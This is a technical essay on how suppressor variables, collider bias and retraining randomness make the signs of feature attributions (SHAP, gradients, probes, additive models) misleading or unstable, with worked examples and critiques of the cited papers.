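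For example, let feature 1 be a loan applicant's income and feature 2 their monthly card spending, with $r_{1y} = 0.6$, $r_{2y} = 0.3$ and $r_{12} = 0.7$. Big spenders repay more often, mostly because they earn more. But based on income alone, we would expect a correlation of 0.42 between spending and repayment, and the actual correlation is only 0.3, so the coefficient for spending is $-0.12/0.51 = -0.24$. If spending had no correlation with repayment, its coefficient would be $-0.42/0.51 = -0.82$.

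| Correlation of spending with repayment | Coefficient for income | Coefficient for spending | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (income alone) | 0.60 | – | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 39% |
| 0 | 1.18 | −0.82 | 71% |

The last row shows classical suppression, with a feature that predicts nothing on its own nearly doubling the variance the model explains. The row above it shows negative suppression, in which a feature has a positive association with the outcome but a negative coefficient. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) credits the concept to Horst (1941), Conger (1974), and Friedman and Wall (2005). Horst wrote about predictors that are independent of the outcome, and Conger proposed a revised definition. Definitions in this literature still partly contradict each other.

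An overseer who reads the coefficient as an association in the data will get the wrong sign under negative suppression, and will see an association that doesn't exist under classical suppression. Neither kind of suppression shows what effect the variable has in the world. In the spending example, the minus sign is probably closer to that effect than the positive correlation is, because someone who spends more of a given income has less left for the loan. So an unexpected sign is not in itself evidence that something has gone wrong.

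Reversals don't require unusual correlations. If every valid combination of the three correlations were equally likely, $\beta_2$ and $r_{2y}$ would have opposite signs in about 15% of cases (exactly $1/4 - 1/\pi^2$). Correlations in real datasets aren't distributed that way, so this figure is only a reference point. These reversals differ from the instability that collinearity causes, because more data would only confirm the −0.24. A Simpson reversal can follow the same arithmetic, with group membership as feature 1.

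### An uninformative input with the larger weight

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular attribution methods do with a classical suppressor. Their model has two inputs,

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

where $z$ is the class to predict, −1 or 1 with equal chance. The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ follow normal distributions with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and have correlation $c$. The second input contains only noise, so nobody could predict the class from it better than by chance.

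Suppose a linear classifier gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of $w$. Its output is the class plus the noise $\eta_1 + w\eta_2$, which has variance

$$s_1^2 + 2wc\,s_1s_2 + w^2s_2^2.$$

This is smallest at $w = -c\,s_1/s_2$, so the optimal weights are proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$. The second weight does not depend on the class, and its sign depends only on whether the two noise terms rise together.

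With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1 and −1.01, so the uninformative input gets the weight that is larger in magnitude. Including this input improves accuracy from about 87%, for a classifier that uses only $x_1$, to about 97% for the optimal classifier. Wilming and colleagues also give a case with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, in which the suppressor's weight is positive and about twice as large as the informative input's. Suppressors can therefore mislead even an overseer who looks only at the highest-ranked features.

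The table shows several methods' results for the first case when both inputs equal 1. An activation pattern, which Wilming and colleagues credit to Haufe and colleagues (2014), is the covariance between each input and the model's output, divided here by the output's variance. A marginal plot shows the model's average output among cases with the same value of a feature.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
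|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME without bins | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | −1.01 |
| Interventional SHAP | 1 | −1.01 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.45 | −0.46 |
| Marginal plot | 0.90 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The first four methods give the overseer scores that reflect the suppressor's weight. At $x_2 = -1$, below the baseline, integrated gradients and interventional SHAP would give +1.01 instead. Conditional SHAP's score for $x_2$ is half the weight times the difference between $x_2$ and its expected value given $x_1$. The score is therefore negative when $x_2$ is higher than expected and positive when it is lower.

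Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, change the suppressor as well. Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when an analyst shuffles a feature's values, is also above zero for the suppressor. The successful methods all use the joint distribution of the inputs, but that isn't sufficient, because conditional SHAP uses it too.

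The paper's formula for integrated gradients mistakenly uses the difference of squares $x_2^2 - x_2'^2$ where a linear model's score has the plain difference $x_2 - x'_2$. With the correction, the suppressor still gets a nonzero score, as Wilming and colleagues conclude. But the squared version gives it the wrong sign for some inputs, such as $x_2 = -1$ with a baseline of zero.

Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are seldom perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Their appendix therefore adds a small share of the signal to the second input, so that $x_2 = \varepsilon z + \eta_2$, and reports that the weights stay the same. That result depends on giving $x_2$ the same mean in both classes, when its means should be $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. With the correct means, the weights are proportional to

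$$\bigl(s_2^2 - \varepsilon c\,s_1s_2,\;\; \varepsilon s_1^2 - c\,s_1s_2\bigr).$$

In the example with variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weight on $x_2$ stays negative until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.63. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, treating high values of $x_2$ alone as a sign of class 1 predicts the class with 66% accuracy. Yet the optimal classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of −0.76 relative to a weight of 1 on $x_1$. This effect, called negative suppression, can occur even when a feature is informative on its own.

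### Breakfast, diabetes and collider bias

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the sign looks absurd. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams (60 on average), $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, as the paper's derivation assumes, the chance of diabetes given both facts is

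$$P(Y=1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take a patient with a reading of 130. The chance of diabetes is 87% if breakfast contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, 21% if it contained 60 and 1% if it contained 80. SHAP scores calculated from these probabilities are negative for large breakfasts, and a careless reader could conclude that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast protects against diabetes.

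A large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading, which makes diabetes less necessary as an explanation. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes among patients as a whole, but among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to be ill. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both influence, and an association that appears only because a collider is held fixed is called collider bias. SHAP introduces this bias whenever it reveals breakfast after glucose, which happens in half of the orders. In the other half, breakfast comes first and scores zero.

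Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. They call a feature a suppressor if a path containing a collider connects it to the outcome. This definition covers the model of Wilming and colleagues, where the class and the noise both influence $x_1$. It also covers features that are informative on their own.

Their second example is of that kind. In an artificial population, the chance of diabetes rises with body mass index (BMI), from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. The model also sees a fasting glucose reading and the patient's average blood sugar. Diabetes raises both measurements, but a high BMI also raises them directly, so a heavy patient is less likely to have diabetes than a light one with the same readings. With three features, SHAP gives one third of the weight to revealing BMI first, which contributes a positive term for a high BMI.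 The other two thirds go to revealing BMI after one or both measurements, which contributes negative terms. These outweigh the positive term, so a high BMI gets a negative score. That sign is the opposite of both the association in the data and the causal effect, since the simulation makes BMI a cause of diabetes.

### SHAP with a causal context

To remove collider bias, Martin and Haufe change how SHAP treats the features it has already revealed, which they call the context. Ordinary conditional SHAP observes the context's values. Their version, causal context SHAP or cc-Shapley, imagines that someone sets them by intervention:

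$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means forcing the features in $S$ to given values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The method averages these terms with the same weights as SHAP. If someone forced a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would no longer be evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would not help predict diabetes. Breakfast therefore scores zero, whatever order the features are added in. Glucose keeps its positive score, which includes the benefit of knowing what the patient ate.

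The cc-Shapley method intervenes only on the context. If it also intervened on the scored feature, every feature in the breakfast example would score zero, because neither eating nor a high reading causes diabetes there. A positive cc-Shapley score therefore still reflects an association, not a causal effect. An overseer who wanted to prevent diabetes by lowering the reading would be as badly misled as before.

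Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. They regressed the outcome on one feature, then added a second feature and compared the first feature's coefficient before and after. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, adding its observed value usually changed the coefficient substantially, while setting its value by intervention left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graph from the data, which is possible because the models are linear with non-Gaussian noise. A scatter plot presents the results without counting sign changes, so it shows the mechanism more clearly than how often it occurs.

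The third test uses measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, and the task is to predict the level of the protein PKA. On its own, the protein PKC has a slightly positive association with PKA. Its ordinary SHAP scores are mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley scores keep the slight positive relation. Many high values of another protein, P38, also get negative SHAP scores that its simple association with PKA doesn't suggest. This test is the closest the study comes to real-world evidence, although Martin and Haufe computed the scores on samples from a model they had fitted to the data. The test also compares the scores with simple associations, so it can't show that the corrected signs match what an experiment on the cells would find.

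In the BMI example, too, the cc-Shapley score for BMI equals its simple association with diabetes, which an analyst could calculate without a causal graph. Martin and Haufe reply that one-feature associations miss interactions, using the product of two fair coins coded 0 and 1 as an illustration. The illustration is wrong as printed, because knowing that one coin shows 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5, so each coin alone is associated with it. An outcome that is 1 only when exactly one coin shows 1 would support their point, since neither coin alone is associated with that outcome.

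The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, and outside special cases, knowing the graph takes expert knowledge. The calculation needs two fitted models for every feature and every possible context, and the number of contexts doubles with each extra feature. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the output and its average. A causal graph also assumes that each variable has a fixed meaning, which isn't true of a pixel.

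### Trained networks and additive models

A trained network might not learn the optimal weights, so suppressors might not matter in practice. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents a benchmark of 64-by-64-pixel images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped block lies on a noisy background. The network has to tell the shapes apart or, in one version, judge whether the shapes match in brightness. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel in some images and smooth in others. When it is smooth, a background pixel gives information about the noise in a nearby shape pixel, so it can act as a suppressor.

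The accuracies suggest that the networks exploit this. In the simplest task, the three kinds of model reached 88% to 90% accuracy on independent noise and about 100% on smooth noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smooth noise.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods and found that smooth backgrounds made the explanations worse in most cases, with more of the importance falling outside the shapes. In two of the tasks, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network beat nearly all of the methods. The benchmark uses the absolute values of the scores, so it measures how much importance the methods give to uninformative pixels, but it would count a score with the wrong sign on the right pixel as correct.

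Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted activation patterns to nonlinear models. Their toy problem shows what happens to the sign. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on whether the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The function

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1s_2$$

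solves the problem exactly. Its slope with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$, which simplifies to $s_1 - s_2$. So the suppressor's sign is positive for one case and negative for the next, depending on which signal is larger, although $x_3$ alone says nothing about the class in any of them.

The PatternLocal method first fits a linear model near the input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples from that neighbourhood. In the toy problem, this reduced the suppressor's average score almost to zero. However, the accompanying proof uses covariances from the whole dataset, which describe the neighbourhood well only if it is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighting makes the features look almost uncorrelated, and the corrected scores approach the original weights. Narrowing the neighbourhood to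 explain one particular input can therefore weaken the correction.

On the XAI-TRIS images, Gjølbye and colleagues report clear improvements with PatternLocal in the two harder tasks they used, except that edge detectors did as well or better on moving shapes against smooth backgrounds. When they increased the share of smooth noise in one task, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if suppressors were the problem.

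The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are less favourable. The table gives two errors: how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the share of importance that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
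| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than integrated gradients. It came first on distance only after Gjølbye and colleagues kept just the highest scores, a choice they defend as closer to how people use such maps. Even then, most of the importance it assigned fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients did better on that measure, but its results varied enormously from scan to scan. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is too strong.

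Additive models offer a cleaner test, because the analyst can see everything they do. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, and many people consider it interpretable without further tools. But a curve can slope downwards for the same reason that a coefficient can be negative. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a correction called PatternGAM. It takes the curve $f_i$ that the full model learned for a feature and refits it alone with a logistic regression:

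$$f_i^{\text{new}}(x_i) = b_i\,f_i(x_i) + d_i.$$

If $b_i$ is near zero, the feature is a classical suppressor and its curve becomes flat. If $b_i$ is negative, the curve turns upside down, which indicates negative suppression.

Clark and colleagues used PatternGAM to examine a model that predicts whether patients die, using MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They found a classical suppressor, a feature that was uninformative about mortality but still had a curve in the model, and a negative suppressor, which was somewhat informative but which the model used in the opposite direction. A doctor who read the negative suppressor's curve as a risk profile would have got the direction backwards. A third feature was predictive on its own, but the full model hardly used it. Reversed signs therefore occur in models of real patients, though examples of single features can't establish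 how often.

### Probes and concept vectors

The same problem arises inside a network. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes the network's internal activations as inputs and predicts some property, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Researchers sometimes go on to treat the probe's weights as the direction in which the network represents that property. If the probe is a standard linear discriminant, its weights are

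$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the property and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ gives the activation pattern, which is simply the difference between the two averages. As Gjølbye and colleagues note, this step removes suppressors completely for such a classifier.

Suppose neuron 1 responds to both deception and answer length, while neuron 2 responds only to length. With the variances and correlation from the table of methods, the probe's weights are 1 and −1.01. A researcher who labelled neurons by their weights would call neuron 2 an honesty neuron, although it is equally active for honest and deceptive answers. The difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest answers points along neuron 1 alone, about 45 degrees from the probe. An attention head that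 lowers the correct answer's score could be misread in a similar way if it cancels noise from another component.

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, use such a direction to test whether a concept raises or lowers a network's output. The suppressor can reverse the result. Suppose a later part of the network computes $h_1 + 1.5h_2$ from the two neurons' activations. Moving one step along the probe's weights changes the output by $1 - 1.5 \times 1.01 \approx -0.52$, so deception seems to lower it. Yet deceptive answers have a higher output than honest ones on average, because they differ only in neuron 1. Adding the probe's weights to the activations to steer the network would therefore push the output in the wrong direction.

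The probe is still the better detector. In this example it would be right 97% of the time, against 87% for the difference between the averages. That difference also includes whatever else separates the two sets of examples. If the deceptive answers were longer on average, it would partly reflect length, which a probe might discount. Regularising the probe by adding a penalty $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ changes the weight ratio in the example from −1.01 to $-0.51/(0.5+\lambda)$, so a heavily penalised probe approaches the difference between the averages. Two researchers who trained probes on the same activations with different penalties could therefore describe neuron 2 quite differently.

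How serious this is in a particular language model depends on how strongly the noise in its activations is correlated. Researchers can check by computing both directions and measuring the angle between them.

### Whether the attribution is right about the model

One could reply that the model does use the suppressor, with the sign shown in the attribution. If someone raises the breakfast carbohydrate entry in a patient's file and leaves the glucose reading unchanged, the predicted risk falls. On this view, the minus sign correctly describes a local effect on the prediction, and readers are mistaken to treat it as a claim about patients.

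The reply is right about gradients. A patient with a reading of 130 who ate 40 grams but reported 80 would lower the predicted risk from 87% to 1%, and an overseer worried about manipulation needs to know that. Deleting the breakfast entry because its sign looked absurd would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues list this unfair rejection of good models among the harms of misreading suppressors, along with interventions on features that can't change the outcome.

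The reply holds for interventional SHAP once the reader has allowed for the baseline, but not for conditional SHAP. Suppose a model in the two-input example ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$. When both inputs equal 1, conditional SHAP still gives $x_2$ a score of +0.51, because its value helps to predict $x_1$. For the optimal model, which does use $x_2$, the score is −0.46. An overseer who read the positive score as a local effect would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ influences the first model's output. Martin and Haufe make the related point that collider bias among the features would remain even if the explanation targeted the model's output instead of the real outcome.

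Even a correct local effect can be a poor guide to how the model treats people. Eating 25 more grams of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 10. In the risk formula, the higher reading and the larger breakfast cancel exactly, so the prediction doesn't change. The prediction shouldn't depend on breakfast, and the minus sign on carbohydrate removes that dependence. The gradient is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model treats breakfast as protection against diabetes.

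The corrections have the opposite weakness. Wilming and colleagues start from a tentative definition on which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This suits a scientist looking for risk factors, but it can hide from an auditor a feature that affects the model's decisions. Suppose marriage has no correlation with repayment but a correlation of 0.7 with household income, as spending did with income in the classical case above. The bank's model would then have a coefficient of −0.82 for marriage. Two applicants with the same household income would get different scores because one of them is married, yet an activation pattern would give marriage a score of zero.

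## Correlated inputs and signs that change when a model is retrained

More data makes it more certain that a suppressor's weight is negative. But when inputs are collinear and data is limited, the sign of a coefficient can depend partly on chance. An overseer may therefore see an attribution change sign after the model is retrained, even though both attributions were accurate for the models they described.

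### How correlation makes a sign uncertain

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from two standardised inputs, salary and monthly deposits, with correlation $r$. Each has a true coefficient of 0.2, and the outcome also contains noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the bank fits a linear regression to $n$ cases, the standard error of each coefficient is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

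Without correlation, only the first factor would remain. The second arises because a regression can estimate salary's coefficient only from the part of salary's variation that deposits don't share, which is a fraction $1-r^2$ of the whole. At $r = 0.95$ that is less than 10%, so 100 cases give about as much information on each coefficient as 10 cases with uncorrelated inputs.

If the noise is normal, the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-0.2/\mathrm{SE})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$:

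| Correlation of the inputs | Standard error | Chance of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 39% |

"Wrong" here means opposite to the true coefficient. The estimate still correctly gives the local effect in the fitted model.

The errors in the two coefficients are negatively correlated, so when one is too high the other tends to be too low. At $r = 0.95$ their sum, 0.4, has a standard error of only 0.10. The regression therefore almost never gets both signs wrong, but in about 53% of samples it gets exactly one wrong. The bank can be confident that salary and deposits together predict repayment without knowing how much each contributes. Two banks with separate samples would disagree about the sign for salary 39% of the time. To bring the chance of a wrong sign back down to 2%, each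 would need more than 1,000 cases.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of language models, uses ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients, to fit 75 feature weights. When the researchers redrew their sample of 2,000 prompts, 77% to 80% of the weights kept their sign and 15 to 17 flipped. They conclude that broad claims about direction are relatively stable, which is fair for the weights as a group. But if every weight were equally unreliable, this rate of agreement would give each an 11% to 13% chance of having the less common sign in any one sample, which is high for an overseer who cares about one particular weight.

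### Models that fit equally well

Refitting a linear regression on the same data always gives the same coefficients. A neural network starts training from random weights, so it can end up as a different function each time, even on the same data. Researchers call all the models that perform about equally well on a task a "Rashomon set", and use "underspecification" for the case where the models differ only in their random training seed.

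The two-input example shows how such models can have opposite signs. Moving the coefficients away from their best values by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the mean squared error by

$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2r\,d_1d_2.$$

When $r$ is near 1, raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount costs almost nothing. Consider two alternatives to the true model:

| Model | Coefficient for salary | Coefficient for deposits | Output when both inputs are 1 | Output when salary is 1 and deposits are −1 |
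|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

At $r = 0.95$, models A and B each have an error less than 1% above the minimum. With uncorrelated inputs, each error would be 18% above the minimum. For an applicant whose inputs both equal 1, A and B produce the same output, but salary contributes +0.5 in A and −0.1 in B, measured against the average applicant. Both attributions are faithful, because changing the salary entry alone would move the two outputs in opposite directions. The predictions differ only for applicants whose salary and deposits diverge, and the data contain too few of these applicants to tell the models apart by accuracy.

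Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, prove a more general version for ridge regression. Among all models whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the range of a feature's coefficient widens as its covariance with another feature grows. For two standardised inputs and no penalty, the coefficient can differ from its best value by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-r^2)}$, which contains the same inflation factor as the standard error. If the bank tolerates 1% more error, a coefficient of 0.2 can range from 0.1 to 0.3 when the inputs are uncorrelated, and from −0.12 to 0.52 when their correlation is 0.95. Unlike the standard error, this range doesn't shrink with more data if the bank keeps the same tolerance.

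### Studies that count sign flips

Neural networks have no formula this simple, so researchers retrain them and compare the attributions. Brunet and colleagues trained 1,224 models on each of three public datasets, which covered missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. The models included logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, with many different settings. They then compared two groups, the 36 best of these models and 100 new models that used the best settings and differed only in the random seed.

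They computed SHAP scores for 1,000 people and recorded how often at least one important score changed sign between two models. A score counted as important if it was among the five largest for either model.

| Models compared | SHAP baseline | Credit card | Loan delinquency | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | average applicant | 20.1% | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| New seed only | sample of applicants | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
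| 36 best of 1,224 | average applicant | 62.7% | 19.5% | 34.2% |
| 36 best of 1,224 | sample of applicants | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |

These rates are per explanation, so if flips rarely coincide, a 20% chance that at least one important score flips means that each score flips in only about 2% to 4% of comparisons. The higher rates for the 36 best models have several causes, since those models differed in type, settings and seed, and the seed determined which cases they trained on. The figures describe contributions, which in a neural network can change sign while the local effect stays the same.

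Agreement between the models' predictions was little help in finding people with unstable explanations. In the credit card and insurance data, the correlation between uncertainty about a person's prediction and agreement about the explanation was between −0.17 and 0.23. For one credit card customer, the models largely agreed on the risk, but the repayment status for one month was among the top reasons in some models and counted in the opposite direction in others. The dataset has similar entries for neighbouring months, so correlation among them is a likely cause. Brunet and colleagues didn't test that or explain the large differences between datasets.

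Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the initial weights. They found that the five most important features almost never changed sign, which seems to conflict with Brunet and colleagues' figure of 10% to 20%. Part of the difference is probably that Ley and colleagues compare signs only for features in the top five of both models. A feature whose score has crossed zero often has a small score in one of the two models, so it drops out of that model's top five and is not compared.

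Agreement was much lower when Ley and colleagues looked at every feature. The table shows how often every feature kept its DeepSHAP sign from one network to another.

| Dataset | Number of features | All signs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 6 | 51% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 23 | 2% |
| German Credit | 70 | 0% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0% |

This is a harsh test for datasets with many features. If features flipped independently, the first three rows would correspond to agreement of about 89%, 91% and 84% per feature. With 90 features, even 94% agreement per feature would leave fewer than 1% of comparisons without a flip. So an overseer can trust the sign of one prominent feature much more than a full list of signs. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout, two common ways of reducing overfitting, to see the full range of explanations.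 Networks trained with these methods might agree more often.

Anyone comparing explanations across models has to separate changes in the model from noise in the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated SHAP runs can differ substantially even for the same person and the same trained model. Brunet and colleagues avoided this noise by using the same random samples for every model, so two identical models would have received identical explanations. An auditor who sees a flipped sign after retraining should first run the explanation twice on the old model.

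The choice of which output to explain can also flip the signs. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained deep networks with different seeds to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Most networks agreed on the direction of the attributions for one class's logit (the raw score that the network converts to a probability), but a minority inverted it. Networks that disagree in this way can still make the same predictions, because with two classes the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. For example, one network can give the tumour class a logit of $s$ and the normal class 0, while another gives them $-s$ and $-2s$. Both produce the same probabilities, but every attribution for the tumour logit has the opposite sign. Attributing the difference between the logits removes this ambiguity.

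### What unstable rankings say about signs

Most of the retraining literature compares rankings of feature importance rather than signs. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and calls this figure conservative because the survey would often have missed moderate instability. Its importance scores are never negative. A typical one is the average absolute SHAP value, which discards the signs of the attributions before the rankings are compared.

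The study's most detailed results concern gradient boosting, a method that adds decision trees one after another. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, the first tree uses one of them more or less by chance, which leaves less for the other to explain in later trees. In an idealised version, the chosen feature has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about ten times as much at a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that models divide importance among correlated inputs arbitrarily, but both inputs could keep a positive effect each time the model is retrained.

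In the regression example, salary and deposits have the same true coefficient, so each is equally likely to get the larger estimate at any correlation. With uncorrelated inputs, their ranking therefore differs between half of all pairs of samples, although each sign is wrong only 2% of the time. So we can't convert the 68% into a rate of sign flips.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that the rank correlation between their attributions is below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Its emphasis on the type of model fits the higher flip rates Brunet and colleagues found when they mixed model types. However, the 2026 study measures the order of attributions, not their signs.

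Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness within a single type of network. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. They varied only the initial weights in some pools, only the order of the training data in others, only the random dropout masks in others, and all three in the rest. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured how many of the highest-scoring features the two shared.

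On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most, and varying everything at once had a similar effect. On the images, the sources of variation differed less in their effects. The pattern was broadly the same for plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, so it probably comes from the networks rather than from any one method. A feature would drop off the list of highest scores whether its score turned strongly negative or only shrank, so the overlap can't show how many signs changed. Still, Apicella and colleagues' results suggest that someone testing the stability of signs in tabular data should vary the initial weights, because a test that only reshuffles the training data could easily make the signs look more stable than they are.

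### Averaging over models

One remedy is to train several models and average their signed scores. Suppose a feature's score varies normally across seeds and has the less common sign in 27% of models. An average over ten models would have that sign only about 3% of the time. If the split were closer to even, with 45% of models having the less common sign, the same reliability would require averaging nearly 240 models.

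Averaging removes the randomness of training, but not the errors that all the models inherit from the same data, so a stable sign can still be wrong. If the bank refits the regression a thousand times on the same 100 cases and averages the results, the coefficient doesn't change, and its chance of having the wrong sign is still 27%. Refitting on resampled cases would show how uncertain the estimate is, but the average would stay close to the original estimate.

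Ley and colleagues built ensembles, which are models that combine the outputs of several networks, and compared each ensemble with others made from different networks. Combining four networks raised the share of comparisons in which every DeepSHAP sign agreed from 39% to 58% on Give Me Some Credit and from 51% to 66% on Adult Income. They then added variants of the networks, made with little extra compute by slightly perturbing the weights and by sampling along paths in weight space where the loss stays low. This raised agreement to 66% on Give Me Some Credit and 78% on Adult Income. On the home equity data, agreement rose only from 2% to 14%. The ensembles predicted at least about as well as single networks.

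For SHAP and integrated gradients, averaging the signed scores of several networks gives exactly the scores of a model that averages their outputs. The averaged scores therefore explain the bank's decisions if the bank uses that averaged model, but they may be wrong about a single network if the bank uses that instead.

Bensmail's experiments with simpler models show how much an averaged explanation can differ from the explanations that went into it. The study fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to the tumour data with different strengths of regularisation. The most and least regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations from a range of models and reported the top 50 genes. In 43 cases, the list combined genes from both extremes more fully than any model the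 researcher had fitted. In a reconstruction of a published workflow, no refitted model contained more than 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list. These experiments compared lists of genes rather than signs, but averaging can have the same effect on signs. Averaging models A and B from the table gives salary and deposits a coefficient of +0.2 each, although A has a negative coefficient for deposits and B has one for salary.

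Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting an attribution's average and its spread across models. For signs, the bank could report the share of retrained models in which the score is positive. Two scores may have the same average even if one is positive in 95% of retrained models and the other in 55%, and an overseer should treat them differently.

### Reporting only the signs that good models share

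Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose the stricter rule of reporting a feature's sign only if it is the same in every model with an acceptable error. For some types of model, checking this doesn't require training every such model. In a linear model, the acceptable coefficients form an ellipsoid, and a formula gives the lowest and highest attribution inside it. The method reports a positive sign if both are positive and no sign if they lie on opposite sides of zero.

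They illustrate the rule with house prices. They removed strongly correlated features, which they suspected would make the disagreement worse, and accepted any model whose error was at most 200 dollars above the minimum. For the cheapest house, the best model gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score, but the accepted models disagreed on its sign. For one of the most expensive houses, all the accepted models gave a very large garage a positive score. So the same set of models can agree on a feature's sign in one case and disagree in another.

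The rule also requires a choice of tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, the method reports signs that a slightly worse model would contradict, and if it is too large, the method has nothing left to report. On income data, the chosen tolerance kept 54% of the statements about signs and relative importance that a single model would have supported. One model that contradicts a statement is enough to block it, even if 999 others support it. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that the contradicting model is also a good one. That is reasonable if an overseer wants to know what the data establish, but it treats a statement that nearly all the models support the same as one that only half support. They also have no way to compute the consensus for neural networks, where the set of good models may be too large to estimate realistically.

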